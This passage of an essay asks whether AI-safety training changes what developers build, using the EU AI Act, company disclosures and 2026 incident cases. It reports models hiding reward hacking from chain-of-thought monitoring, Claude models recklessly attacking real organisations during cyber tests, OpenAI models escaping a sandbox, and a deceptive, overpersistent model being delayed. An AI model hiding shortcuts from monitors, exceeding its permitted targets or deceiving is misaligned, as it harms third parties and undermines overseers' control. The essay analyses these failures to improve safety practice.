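| Current, from July 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, with no specific level guaranteed for anyone |

The original wording of the *EU AI Act* referred to an outcome, since staff had to reach a "sufficient level" of knowledge. The current wording requires companies to take measures to help their staff learn, but does not hold them responsible for how much each person knows afterwards.

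Companies are also free to choose the form of training. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that anything from self-study to a course in several stages may be suitable, depending on the risks and on what staff already know. Companies don't need a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator does recommend recording each measure's content, length and participants, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed. Such records could prove that engineers took part in training, but not whether they ran different tests afterwards.

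The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends that companies regularly evaluate their training and offer refreshers, which is more useful but not mandatory. Article 4 is also limited because it refers to people who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems. That phrase describes an office worker using a chatbot better than an engineer choosing training data, although the regulator tells companies to consider the people who develop AI as well.

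The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is aimed more directly at developers. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for large models, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for a "healthy risk culture". Examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. The chapter also suggests anonymous surveys to check whether employees feel able to raise a concern and know where to take it.

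These measures fit practitioners' accounts better than a literacy course does, because many interviewees describe colleagues who agree with a concern and launch anyway. But a survey in which 90% of staff say they feel free to object still measures only attitudes.

### What companies disclose about their own training

Microsoft reported in its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that 99% of employees had completed a course on responsible AI, part of its yearly training on business conduct, by the end of 2023. That is impressive for a company with more than 200,000 employees, but completing a course is only the first step toward changing what people build. Because the course was for all employees, it also could not have covered the work of building models in much depth.

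Google (2025) lists $120 million for AI education and training "around the world" among its achievements in responsible AI, along with more than 300 research papers. The spending figure doesn't measure the effects of that training or describe the training of Google's own engineers. In a report on the OECD's transparency website, Google also describes a map of safety, privacy and security risks that helps staff see which ones matter for a particular launch. Staff can consult the map, like a checklist, when they make the decision.

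OpenAI and Anthropic write far more about how they test and contain their models than about how they teach their employees. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's practices for models covered by the AI Act, and is used alongside the older Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks. This emphasis is reasonable if tests and release rules improve safety more than courses do, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge what the courses contribute.

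### What safety courses count

Courses for people who want to work on AI safety have better records, because the organisers follow their graduates. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses, reported that 37% of participants in its 2022 AI alignment course were working on AI safety, up from 5%. In 2024, MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research or similar work. ARENA, a bootcamp of several weeks in London that teaches engineering skills for safety research, publishes participants' ratings of their own skills and their job plans. Google DeepMind's course on the safety of advanced AI is open to anyone and consists of recorded talks and exercises that take about 75 minutes.

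Only 46% of the about 157 MATS alumni answered the survey. The true share working in the field would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably nearer the middle, though alumni with a job in the field have more reason to reply to the programme that helped them get it.

Self-selection is a bigger problem than the missing replies. People apply to MATS because they want to do safety research, and the programme picks those who seem most likely to succeed. Many would have found such work anyway. BlueDot's before-and-after comparison has the same weakness, and the field was also hiring quickly in those years. The courses could test their effect fairly easily, because they get more good applicants than they have places. Suppose a course had 100 borderline applicants and drew lots for 50 places. If 20 of those admitted and 15 of the others worked in AI safety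 two years later, the estimated effect of the course would be about five extra people working in the field.

A course can lead a graduate into a safety career without changing any product. The graduate may take a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, in which case the number of people working on safety stays the same. The graduate may also do excellent research that no company uses, or that a company uses only in a model that already had a similar safeguard.

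Still, moving people into safety jobs has an advantage over training them in their current jobs, because somebody hired to test models for dangerous behaviour has the time to do it and usually some authority. A product engineer returning from a workshop tends to lack both. If I had to choose, based on the studies of software teams, I would pick a course that turned five engineers into full-time safety researchers over one that made 500 engineers slightly more aware of the risks. But the career figures don't show which course would change products more, because nobody has tracked what either group went on to build.

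### Founders who feared AI and built it

Awareness of AI's dangers can also lead people to develop AI. Several founders of the leading AI companies were worried about AI before they started their companies, and some gave that worry as a reason for starting them.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later, in an email to Elon Musk that became public through a lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop its development and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, calls its decision to build a technology it considers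 dangerous "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

Altman has even credited one of the best-known people warning about AI with speeding it up. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting many of the field's founders interested. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.)

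The founders reasoned that AI was dangerous, that somebody would build it regardless, and that they would build it more safely. Someone who accepts the first belief but rejects either of the others has good reason to stay out of the field. A course that teaches only the danger therefore doesn't address the most important part of the decision, which depends on what students already believe about competitors and themselves. Founders' statements are also weak evidence of their motives, because ambition, curiosity or money could have led them to start the same companies, and fear of AI is a more flattering explanation.

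The companies can reply that they kept their promises. They set up safety teams and wrote policies that require them to run tests before release, and some of these policies have had consequences. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, as the company's Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

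Critics answer that companies write these policies themselves and decide what counts as meeting them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, the same month, Anthropic judged that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Jan Leike, who had led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

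The safety teams are evidence that the founders' concern had some effect on their products, but not that the world is safer than if they had read less about AI risk and gone into another business. Other companies might have built similar models a few years later, with either more care or less. The founding of these companies may be the largest effect that awareness of AI risk has had on what people build, and it is unclear whether that effect was good.

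### Google's penalty on written reasoning

The three cases from 2026 are smaller and easier to follow, but none has a comparison group, so nobody can say what the same company would have done with better- or worse-trained staff. A case can still show which step in the process failed.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the real task. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Google avoids such penalties for this reason, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company applied one by accident.

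The run was small and was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the model's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Anyone who tracked only the mentions would have thought that the problem had more than halved. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1).

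In a similar run where the penalty was not based on the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. So penalizing the reasoning is probably what made the model stop mentioning them in the other run.

Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the accident, at least for the company as a whole, since Google had a position against the practice. An individual engineer may not have known about that position, but one who did could still fail to notice a setting that let the model's reasoning reach the program that scores it. Hiding the reasoning from that program by default would protect even a team that had never heard of the problem.

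Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to the scoring system during training several times. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, collects the incidents from the company's own reports. One technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two other models. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes. With Claude Opus 4, a still earlier model, the company seems not to have made clear whether its staff should avoid the practice.

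That last case is the one where a lesson, or just an instruction, might have been enough. The post suggests that somebody could have looked for the error that affected 8% of episodes by inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. The chance of missing it would have been about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, which would have taken an automatic test to find.

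The post adds that the inspector would have to know that the reasoning was not supposed to be there. Such a check needs one well-informed person, whereas a training programme is meant to inform hundreds. One reader of the post guessed that the engineers who run the systems and the safety staff had not talked to each other. Another doubted that the error did any harm, because scores in the affected tasks, such as office work, might have depended only on the result. Others replied that a scoring system could easily mark a model down if its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat.

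Anthropic traced the problem to several faulty settings in code that had grown messy over time. In April 2026 it paused all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which its models practise) for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the system so that this mistake would be harder to make, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used again. They found faults of various kinds in more than 10% of the environments.

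Some faulty environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed warnings from automatic monitors as false alarms. Training reviewers might help, and Anthropic is in a good position to find out because it already collects the data. It could teach a random half of the people who build environments about reward hacking, then compare how many of each group's new environments are faulty. To detect a fall in the share of faulty environments from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 environments from each group, or rather more if each person builds several. This would measure a product outcome, or something very close to one.

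### Tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic pays outside partners to test how well its models can break into computer systems. The partners build imaginary companies for the models to attack, and the tests are supposed to run without internet access. In July 2026 the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that some tests had been online by mistake, and that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

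The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. Neither knew that the connection was open, and the models were told in their instructions that it was closed. Everyone involved presumably understood why a model with hacking skills should not be online during such a test, but no course could have taught them that this particular connection was open, so somebody had to check it. Anthropic says that testing the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

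There was also a gap in understanding, because a test that contains only imaginary companies looks harmless. Anthropic later concluded that it had to change how it thought about such risks. The spring security effort, which reassigned 150 engineers, had the time and authority that most training lacks. It still missed the tests, especially those run by outside partners, which shows that people can be given months to deal with a list of dangers and do nothing about one that isn't on it.

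On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs two days later, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents. None of the organisations it managed to contact had noticed them.

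This is the clearest example in the three cases of information changing what developers did. Other studies also hint that people respond to stories of real failures. But this story had three advantages that an ordinary course lacks. It came from a direct competitor, described almost the same kind of test, and reached people who could halt the work within hours.

Anthropic first described this as mainly an operational failure, and said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude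 wrote, and that it had done so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Anthropic's own researchers have shown that a model's written reasoning can be misleading, so this case suggests that even experts can overlook a problem they know well when they are short of time.

Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, so a release requirement based on them would not have stopped these models. The checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real. The company has since added one. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in its training explain the improvement, but has only some evidence for this.

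Anthropic has also asked every partner that tests unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules. The company says partners must check before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems it may touch, and watch the test as it happens. Much of this could have appeared in a training guide years ago, but partners now have to agree to it to run the tests.

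### A model that did not meet the bar

OpenAI's case went better. In September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the delay, said the model was also more deceptive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

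In this case, researchers knew what to look for, a test found it, and the result was enough to stop a launch. In interviews, people who work on responsible AI often describe knowing what to look for and finding it, but without the result being enough to stop a launch. If OpenAI had had the same researchers and the same test but no standard to meet, it would have had to weigh their findings against the release date.

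The bar was new, or at least higher than before. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter safety requirements for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August. For GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before even the company's own staff can use it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company now monitors its models across most of their uses, having learned that isolation alone could not contain them. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

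The requirement may not fully explain OpenAI's delay. According to Beaumont, the company announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over how people could abuse its models. OpenAI might have released the same model in a quieter month, or held it back even without a formal requirement.

Education could have played a part that the case report doesn't mention. Somebody at OpenAI had to know that a more persistent model might go beyond its instructions before anyone could write a test for it, and somebody had to persuade the company to make the test binding. They may have learned about the risk from a course, a paper or an argument with a colleague. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, so the people who wrote it learned about the risk more than two and a half years before the framework slowed Astra.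 An evaluation that followed a course's graduates for six months would have missed that effect.
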